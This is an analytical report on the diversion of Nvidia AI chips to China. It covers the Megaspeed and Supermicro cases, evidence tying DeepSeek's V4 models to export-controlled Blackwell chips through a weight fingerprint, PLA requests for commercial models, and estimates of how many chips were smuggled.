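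In August 2025, during the American investigation, Teter emailed the agents in charge, writing that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The New York Times first reported this on 9 November 2026, and *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its account. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the rules, according to a Commerce official. Some officials nevertheless thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, which stopped suddenly late in 2025, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

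The government's account does not mention Nvidia. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to. In their joint statement, the two departments said that Justice "took the lead role in the criminal investigation" after the June inspection, but did not mention a pause or Teter's emails. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that they did not identify the reports.

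Both versions, including the Times's, say that the Justice Department asked for the pause, but they differ over the reason. Prosecutors often take over when a regulator's case looks criminal, and they may want the regulator to stop interviewing witnesses. But they might equally have stepped in because Nvidia's approach had compromised the Commerce team. The sequence of events fits both explanations, but the written request for the pause might show which is right if it gives a reason.

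Either way, the criminal case continued. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the Justice Department had been investigating with Commerce and the FBI for more than a year. His statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Nvidia's lawyer had the inquiry stopped, though it doesn't rule out a delay.

Singapore's part of the case has produced fewer results. In February 2026 the police decided they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. The ministry also complains that Supermicro, whose records could help establish where the servers went, provided "limited cooperation",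 and that repeated requests to the US authorities achieved little.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, shows why investigators examine ownership as well as shipments. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and went on to buy about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

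Unnamed US officials believe that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows Over Megaspeed* (Gooding, 2026) relays a New York Times report that other Megaspeed executives were also in contact with China's main spy agency. China denies the claims, and Singapore did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage. Even if true, the allegation about her would not show where the missing chips went.

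### The blacklisting and the first charges

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Its filing, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. A company can meet that standard without having diverted a chip, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say a diversion occurred. The rule lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand, which supports the reported link to the Chinese firm but does not establish who owns them now.

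Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws. In a statement on 12 November, it said it took its export-control obligations "extremely seriously", had cooperated with the US authorities and had hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs. An inventory that listed serial numbers and that outsiders could check would be the best available test of the 50,000-chip gap.

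The first charges to mention Megaspeed came on 8 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an expanded version of the Supermicro case from March, with a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, used his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and coordinated their shipment to China. Shao and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a Supermicro sales manager, are fugitives. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, is awaiting trial. According to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026), Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

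The indictment adds evidence that trade data and registries could not provide. In April 2025 Liaw allegedly thanked Shao in a message for "bringing big business". Prosecutors say Liaw then told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). They also allege that "Owner-1", an executive whose career matches Alice Huang's, "maintained a leadership role" at Megaspeed after stepping down and continued to work with Shao.

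If the allegation about the front company is true, it could explain part of the error in Nvidia's sales count, because the sales would have been in another firm's name. At eight chips each, 1,000 servers hold about 8,000 chips, roughly a sixth of the 50,000. The purchase alone does not show how many of those servers stayed in Megaspeed's data centres and how many went to China.

The US attorney in the case, Jamie McDonald, separately alleged that some customers who received diverted servers had "ties to the Chinese military". Prosecutors also allege that Shao owns a company that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Owning such a company would make him an alarming middleman, but it would not show that anyone used the chips to design a missile.

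Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant, though federal prosecutors are investigating her alleged part in the scheme. The charges include no allegation that Nvidia or Jensen Huang took part, and Nvidia says it is cooperating with the authorities. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". That is a fair description of a server that passes through several brokers, but it is a weaker defence in the case of Megaspeed, because Megaspeed was a partner and Nvidia had inspected its premises and tried to count its chips.

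## Linking a trained model to restricted chips and to the military

Tracing a server into China does not show how it was used there. Many claims that diverted chips help the PLA depend on the chips having been used to train an AI model that the military then adopted. Most of these claims concern DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. US officials have accused it of obtaining banned chips and helping the Chinese military, and PLA units have asked for its models by name.

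### Why a model's hardware is hard to identify

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. The file works on any chip with enough memory and suitable software. A model trained on Nvidia chips can later run on Huawei's, so finding it on a Chinese chip is no evidence of which chips it was trained on.

The size of a model doesn't identify the hardware either. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter (a weight that the model uses at a given moment) and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on the models it released that April, gives both numbers for the larger one, V4-Pro. It has 49 billion active parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens. If the chips achieve 35% of their rated 16-bit speed, the training works out as follows:

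- Total work: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 trillion trillion operations.
- On H800s, the variant of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China: 7.8 million chip-hours, or about five months on 2,048 chips.
- On B200s, from Nvidia's restricted Blackwell generation: 3.4 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,300 chips.

DeepSeek has said it used 2,048 H800s for an earlier model. The older chips could therefore have produced V4-Pro too, given enough time.

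Investigators need other evidence to choose between these possibilities. A developer's technical report may name the chips, although a company with smuggled hardware has good reason not to mention it. Invoices and data-centre logs would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. Officials may know more from intelligence that they cannot publish.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and disclosed in its technical report that the full training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, builds on V3.

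Any H800s that DeepSeek bought before October 2023 remained lawful to use. DeepSeek also had access to 10,000 older Nvidia GPUs that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought in 2021. DeepSeek gave V3's computing cost as $5.58 million, which many experts doubted. That figure covers one training run at an assumed rental price, so a much larger true budget would not by itself be evidence of banned chips.

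The V4 report discloses less about the chips used. Its training sections detail the data, batch sizes and learning rates, but not the type or number of chips. The description of later training refers to "our GPU cluster", which suggests Nvidia hardware, since the report calls Huawei's chips NPUs. DeepSeek tested a technique for speeding up calculations on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that does not show that the model was trained on Huawei chips.

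A company's silence about its hardware is only limited evidence that it used restricted chips. Beijing has issued guidance to limit Chinese AI companies' use of foreign chips, so a company might avoid mentioning even lawful Nvidia hardware.

DeepSeek's more recent disclosures concern Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes code for running V4.1 Flash, a later model, on them, but this does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train it. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper report that DeepSeek also plans to train its next generation, V5, on Ascend chips.

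### What US officials alleged

Two anonymous officials made the main public allegations to Reuters. A senior State Department official spoke in June 2025, and NDTV carried the interview in *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. A senior Trump administration official spoke in February 2026, and Deccan Herald carried the report.

| Allegation | Evidence shown | Reply |
|---|---|---|
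| DeepSeek has "large volumes" of H100s (2025) | None | Nvidia said its review indicated lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s |
| It sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get chips (2025) | None. The official would not say whether it succeeded | DeepSeek did not respond |
| It willingly supports China's military and intelligence operations (2025) | A count of more than 150 mentions in procurement records, which Reuters could not verify | China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond |
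| It trained its new model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia (2026) | None. The official would not say how the government knew | Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond |

China's embassy in Washington responded to the 2026 allegation by objecting to "expansive use of export controls" and to politicising trade and technology, but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

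Three people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival company's chief executive had suggested. Reuters could not establish the number. Nvidia's response was about the chips DeepSeek used, so both accounts could be true if DeepSeek owned some H100s but trained its published models on H800s.

The 150 procurement mentions are weak evidence of willing support, because a PLA unit can name DeepSeek in a tender without any contact with the company. The official also made the stronger claim that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and that its help went beyond making models openly available. A contract or payment record could confirm this, but the official produced neither.

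Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises an earlier report of the Blackwell allegation, published in December 2025 and based on unnamed sources. Companies allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the server makers to inspect the sites, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. This account and the official's may not be independent, because both could come from the same intelligence.

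The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips and, according to Virginia Business, would publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei's. The training sections of the V4 report don't make that claim, but they don't name Nvidia's chips either. For half a year, the public had little evidence beyond the official's statements.

### The chip fingerprint in the weights

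In November 2026, the research group Unemployment Labs found that published weights can retain a trace of the hardware. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, links both V4 models to Blackwell chips.

The method looks for what remains of a model's starting values.

1. Before training begins, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers, which it calculates from a starting value called a seed.
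2. A GPU divides this job among parallel threads. The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and it affects which number ends up in which position.
3. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint resemblance to the original values.
4. Researchers recreate the starting values for many seeds and thread counts, and check which set best resembles the published weights.

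A faint resemblance is enough because a model has so many weights. The random error in a correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of values compared. Across 10 billion weights, the error is about 0.00001, so a correlation of 0.001 would be 100 standard errors ("sigma") above chance.

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. In a search of that size, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest match for each of the six Chinese models that he attributes to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

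V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, matches a 148-core chip, the B200 or B300. V4-Pro matches a 152-core chip, the GB200 or GB300. DePue confirmed the V4-Flash result on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out the only known alternative, specially configured chips from AMD. He considers that alternative very unlikely for V4-Pro, and AMD's chips are restricted too. Other researchers can repeat the analysis because the weights are public.

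The fingerprint identifies only the chip that generated the model's starting weights. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that it does not show where training took place or who owned the chips. DeepSeek could have created the starting weights on one machine and copied them to another for training. That would be odd, because developers normally do both on the same cluster and DeepSeek had nothing to gain from using a restricted chip just to create the starting weights. The fingerprint is therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, and good evidence that it trained V4 on them.

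The fingerprint cannot resolve the older dispute over whether DeepSeek used H100s. DePue finds that V3 matches Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, but the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same trace. DeepSeek's stated training time also does little to distinguish the H800 from the H100, because both chips compute at the same speed at 16 bits.

### Nvidia's documents and the January 2026 letter

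On 28 January 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek. His letter draws on records the committee obtained from Nvidia (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The passages he quotes provide little evidence, although company records are usually among the best sources available to an investigator.

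Moolenaar writes that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently on H800s through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quotes internal Nvidia reporting that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Both phrases had already appeared in DeepSeek's V3 report. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, quotes the GPU-hours phrase from that report. In these passages, Nvidia's staff seem to be repeating their customer's own account. Other records may show what Nvidia's engineers contributed, but Moolenaar does not quote them.

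The other examples are Nvidia's proposal to offer DeepSeek as a NIM, a ready-made package that companies can run on Nvidia hardware, and its use of R1 to write code for its GPUs. These steps could have made DeepSeek's models more popular, but they did not supply the company with chips.

Moolenaar gives no dates for the help. Any assistance with training V3 must have come before its release in December 2024, while the work with R1 came after that model existed. The dates matter because Nvidia could sell H800s freely for only part of 2023, though it could have kept supporting chips it had already sold long after that.

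Moolenaar's letter does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He acknowledges that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist when the two companies worked together, that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia gave it "standard technical support". Helping a civilian customer get better performance from lawfully purchased chips is ordinary business. The legal position could have been different if Nvidia had known of a military project, but Moolenaar does not say that it did.

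His case about the PLA rests on later military use of DeepSeek's models. Citing research from the Jamestown Foundation and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two Washington think tanks, he writes that military hospitals and mobilisation planners had begun to use the models, and that the PLA was testing them for command and intelligence work. The title of the Reuters report, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026), correctly places the military use after Nvidia's help.

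Moolenaar overstates the case when he argues that selling chips to apparently civilian buyers will "inevitably" break the restrictions on military use. He infers that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology to the armed forces, makes it impossible to separate civilian from military customers. The PLA's adoption of a published model shows that civilian AI can be useful to soldiers, but it does not show that the PLA used DeepSeek's chips or that DeepSeek trained the model for it. The H200 rule bars licensed buyers from giving the military access to the chips themselves, and downloading a model's weights does not give it that access.

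Nvidia describes the relationship as a way to promote the AI "ecosystem" and improve its products. Jensen Huang said in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chips, because it could not rely on them. Even if he is right, a PLA unit that avoids Nvidia hardware can still use a model that someone else trained on Nvidia chips.

### PLA requests for commercial models

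CSET has better evidence of the military's interest, since its researchers read the PLA's own notices. McFaul and Bresnick found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-technology company iFlytek and others. Three have dates:

- **March 2025.** A unit in Anhui province wanted a range for practising cyberattacks that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. The required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
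- **May 2025.** The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s planned to use "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.
- **August 2025.** A unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images.

Other requests involve a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and one for "psychological attack" and propaganda. None of these requests shows that a unit received a working system. McFaul and Bresnick say that their data does not support comprehensive claims about what military AI the PLA has adopted.

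The requests also differ in how much they depend on DeepSeek. Translation and document writing are office tasks that many models can do. A system that plans network attacks needs a more capable model and has clearer military value. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May request was probably a version of Meta's open model Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers and released that January. Meta, an American company, had done most of the training, so the PLA could have obtained most of that model even if DeepSeek had been denied chips.

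### Three claims that need separate proof

Public accounts of DeepSeek often conflate three claims: that DeepSeek trained its models on restricted chips, that someone obtained the chips unlawfully, and that the military benefited as a result. The evidence for each claim differs between the two generations of models.

| Claim | V3 and R1 (December 2024, January 2025) | V4 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
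| Restricted chips trained the model | Weak. DeepSeek names H800s, which Nvidia sold openly in 2023 | Good. The weights match Blackwells, and a US official had already named them |
| Somebody obtained the chips unlawfully | Disputed. Sources report some banned H100s, but their role in training is unknown | Plausible, but the supply route rests on unnamed sources |
| The military gained from the model | Good evidence that PLA units wanted DeepSeek's models, little about results | CSET's dated requests are all older than V4 |

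The strongest evidence about chips and the strongest evidence about the military therefore concern different models. PLA units asked for DeepSeek's models in 2025, when the newest ones available to them had been trained on lawful H800s, according to the company. The Blackwell fingerprint is in V4, which came out eight months after the last dated request. The PLA may well use V4 too, since anyone can download it, but showing that it does would require separate evidence.

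The second claim is hard to prove even for V4. DePue states that his findings do not show where the chips were or whether anyone violated export controls. If DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, it is hard to see how they got there lawfully, because the United States has barred their sale to China and nobody has reported a licence. If they were in a rented data centre in Southeast Asia, the same fingerprint might reflect remote access that was lawful at the time.

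A third possibility is that a foreign subsidiary bought the chips. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that officials worried about a gap in the rules for such purchases. The model's weights cannot show which of these routes was used, but customs records, serial numbers or a rental contract could.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The charge concerns whether the men deceived a supplier of servers, so a conviction would not by itself show that DeepSeek received the servers or knew how they had been obtained.

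### Why open models complicate enforcement

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and users had downloaded the models more than 75 million times by February 2026, according to Virginia Business. A PLA unit can download and use them without signing a contract, paying DeepSeek or telling the company what it is doing. Contractors can also build them into military products without DeepSeek's involvement.

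That weakens the third claim as grounds for action against a chip seller or DeepSeek. The military end-use rule depends on what an exporter knows about the use of its goods. A company that sells chips to a civilian laboratory may reasonably expect the laboratory to publish a model, and may expect some soldiers to download it. If that were enough to make the laboratory a military end user, the same reasoning would apply to Meta, whose Llama probably supplied most of the model in the May 2025 request.

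The case for enforcement would be stronger if DeepSeek had customised a model for a weapons programme, trained one on military data or sent engineers to a PLA institute. The State Department official's claim about technology services suggests that it may have done something of this kind, but the supporting evidence is missing. Blacklisting DeepSeek would require less proof than prosecuting it, but the government had not blacklisted it by June 2025, and DeepSeek was not among the companies listed with Megaspeed in November 2026.

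### The case for limiting civilian training

McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls can weaken the PLA even when every buyer is civilian. They believe commercial laboratories, rather than the Chinese government, develop the country's best models. If the PLA relies on those models, anything that slows the laboratories will also slow the military. This argument would apply even if DeepSeek had not intended to help the military and the PLA owned no American chips.

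At the speeds assumed earlier, the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted would take about 55 years to train V4-Pro, even if the model fitted in their memory. Somebody with thousands of chips therefore has to train such a model before the laboratory can adapt it.

The PLA's loss is harder to estimate. In its V4 report, DeepSeek estimates that its best model trails the leading American ones by three to six months in reasoning. If chip controls delayed the next model by another six months, a unit that translates documents would lose little, because older models already do that well. A unit planning cyberattacks might lose more, since newer models are much better at such work. Either could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, or switch to an open model from another country.

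Military AI also depends on things that chips cannot provide. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an article by McFaul, Bresnick and Probasco, who note that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks data such as classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars and weapons. A better commercial model would not fill those gaps, though it could help the PLA make better use of the data it has.

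The effect of export controls also depends on how well Chinese laboratories can train models without Nvidia chips. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend chips, the model's quality and training time will be evidence of this. A strong V5 would suggest that restricting American chips delays Chinese laboratories only briefly, provided that its weights show no sign of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

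## Estimating how much has been diverted

Smugglers hide their work and investigators have probably missed most of it, so researchers have to estimate the national total from partial evidence rather than add up known cases such as Megaspeed and Supermicro. In the most detailed attempt, published in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China in breach of US export controls, whoever bought them.

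Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, working from known diversions out of legitimate supply chains and from sellers inside China, where the smuggled chips reach buyers. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle of these totals.

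### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, involving about 157,000 chips. These are equivalent to 282,000 H100s (H100e), because many are Blackwells and a B200 counts as more than two H100s. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, together 89% of the total. The largest of the other ten cases is Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, with about 10,000 chips.

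Epoch AI makes two adjustments to estimate total smuggling from the listed cases. It keeps about 80% of the listed amount, since some allegations will prove false or exaggerated, and then divides by the share of all smuggling that it thinks has been detected. A simplified version starts with 282,000 × 0.8 = 225,600 H100e. The middle column below shows that number divided by different detection rates.

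| Detection rate | Total from all listed chips (H100e) | Total after discounting the two largest cases (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25%, which gives 902,000 in the simple version. The published median for this route is only 530,000, mainly because the two largest cases carry discounts of their own. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro hardware reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. Taking the middle of each range:

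- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = about 106,000 H100e.
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = about 55,500 H100e.
- The other ten cases: about 30,000 H100e.
- Total after keeping 80%: 191,500 × 0.8 = about 153,000 H100e.

The right-hand column shows 153,000 divided by each detection rate. At 25%, the result is now 612,000, much closer to 530,000. Discounts on the smaller cases and the shape of the simulated distributions presumably explain the remaining difference. The ends of the published 90% range, 180,000 and 1.6 million, are also close to the hand-calculated results at 80% and 10%.

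The study's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate, which is 255,000 H100e at a 60% detection rate and 191,000 at 80%. The published lower bound fits 80% better, though other uncertain inputs also widen the range.

The bigger problem is that nobody has measured a detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on those for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It set the rate higher than for some other kinds of illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is sensible, but the true rate could still be 15% or 50%, and the estimated total is more than three times as large at 15% as at 50%.

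The result also depends heavily on Megaspeed. If Nvidia is right that it later found the missing chips, removing them lowers the hand-worked total at 25% from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e. Some chips may also be counted twice, in both of the two largest cases. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the main buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies, but prosecutors alleged in December 2026 that people in the Supermicro scheme had also supplied Megaspeed.

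### Counting sellers inside China

For its second method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Sellers are fairly easy to find because they advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and its reporters had been in direct contact with 25 of them.

Grunewald and Fist (2025) had already built a model from such reports for *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They found 132 listings for restricted chips or servers on three Chinese online marketplaces. They assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers were active in 2024, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Epoch AI largely reused these ranges.

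A rough calculation for 2024 uses the geometric mean of each range, which is the square root of its two ends multiplied together. This suits estimates that could be several times too high or too low.

- Sellers: √(38 × 150) = about 75.
- Chips per seller per year: √(204 × 12,000) = about 1,560.
- Chips sold: 75 × 1,560 = 117,000.
- Allowing for buyers who arrange their own smuggling: 117,000 ÷ 0.82 = about 143,000.

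In the last step, Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find. Its published estimate for 2024, which combines both routes, is 169,000 chips, but multiplying the two lowest inputs gives fewer than 8,000 and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million.

Sales per seller are the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist averaged the cases in news reports and got about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of their model's range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000 chips in 2024. They set the upper end much higher because reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. This is reasonable, since a few large dealers could easily outsell everyone else, but it means that most of the estimated volume comes from sales nobody has counted. Grunewald and Fist also acknowledge that they focused on how smuggling could succeed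 and probably understated its difficulties.

Epoch AI had less information about sellers in 2025, so it widened the range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger dealers from April to July, when the US restriction on the H20 pushed Chinese buyers towards smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips over those months, almost $400 million of it through one dealer, Gate of the Era. For both years together, the seller-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

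### Combining the two routes

Epoch AI combined the routes by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the known cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the other route's median of 700,000 than to the known cases' 530,000, despite this weighting.

This happens because both routes produce a few very large totals, which pull up the average. Suppose each route were equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million. The median of each would be 500,000. But if one drew a result from each route at random and averaged the two, the median of those averages would be 650,000.

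Averaging also narrows the range, because a very low result from one route seldom coincides with a very low result from the other, so the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either route's own. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two routes are largely unrelated, but the routes share evidence. Five of the twelve listed cases also appear in Epoch AI's evidence on sellers, and Epoch AI notes that the servers the Financial Times found on sale may include some from the Supermicro case. Treating the two routes as competing answers instead of averaging them gives a lower bound of about 200,000 H100e. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range.

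Epoch AI calculates that 660,000 H100e would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China. It puts the capacity that China imported legally or made itself at roughly 1.2 million H100e, so the share works out as follows:

- At the median: 660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) = 35%.
- At the lower bound: 290,000 ÷ 1,490,000 = 19%.
- At the upper bound: 1,600,000 ÷ 2,800,000 = 57%.

The answer to whether most of China's AI computing power was smuggled is therefore "probably not, but possibly".

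### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's and might seem to confirm it. The CNAS model's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds a simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets, puts the CNAS figure slightly lower.

| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
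|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years, H100e | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

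The estimates differ more in H100 equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled newer chips. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and their sales largely from CNAS, and people who had worked on the other two estimates commented on its study before publication. All three estimates, and some testimony to Congress, also depend on the same few press investigations. For example, Gregory Allen told the House science committee about eight smuggling networks that journalists at The Information had found, each with deals worth more than $100 million. If those journalists' sources exaggerated, the estimates and the testimony would all overstate the smuggling.

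A single case, the Supermicro charges made public in March 2026, raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought it about as likely as not that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put the number of smuggled high-performance chips in the tens of thousands. Smuggling grew, but so did reporting on it, and the estimates can't fully separate the two effects.

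ChinaTalk also compared its result with a separate estimate of the computing power China would need to train and run its AI models. Both were about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This agreement supports the estimate of China's total but provides little evidence about smuggling. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, so the smuggled part could be zero or twice as large as estimated and the two totals would still roughly agree.

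The smuggled share also depends on which total is used. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e is 25% of the capacity it counts inside China, but 16% of the total that includes capacity rented abroad.

Later publications can make a single estimate look like several. Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its public data on who owns AI chips on 30 April (*Changelog*, 2026), so anyone who uses that data to work out China's capacity is repeating the estimate. In October, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cited "one estimate" of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 466,000.

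### Evidence published since April 2026

The best new check is Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), which compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because a smuggler has reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but can declare the goods openly in China.

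At the Supermicro case's ratio of chips to dollars, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. This single route would then account for just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Juniewicz also wrote the April study, but the $3.2 billion figure comes from customs data rather than indictments or brokers' accounts.

But trade records can differ for innocent reasons. China generally records where imports were made, while Malaysia may record only where its exports go next. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could then count as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. The totals also include servers without restricted chips. The gap therefore supports the idea that smuggling ran into billions of dollars, but it is not an estimate of the amount smuggled.

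A possible case much larger than any on Epoch AI's list emerged in November. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* connects Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive, with shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts this at about 240,000 banned chips moved into China, though he notes it is unclear how many were also among Megaspeed's purchases. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) more cautiously describes a network that supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and says the account did not establish how much had physically reached China.

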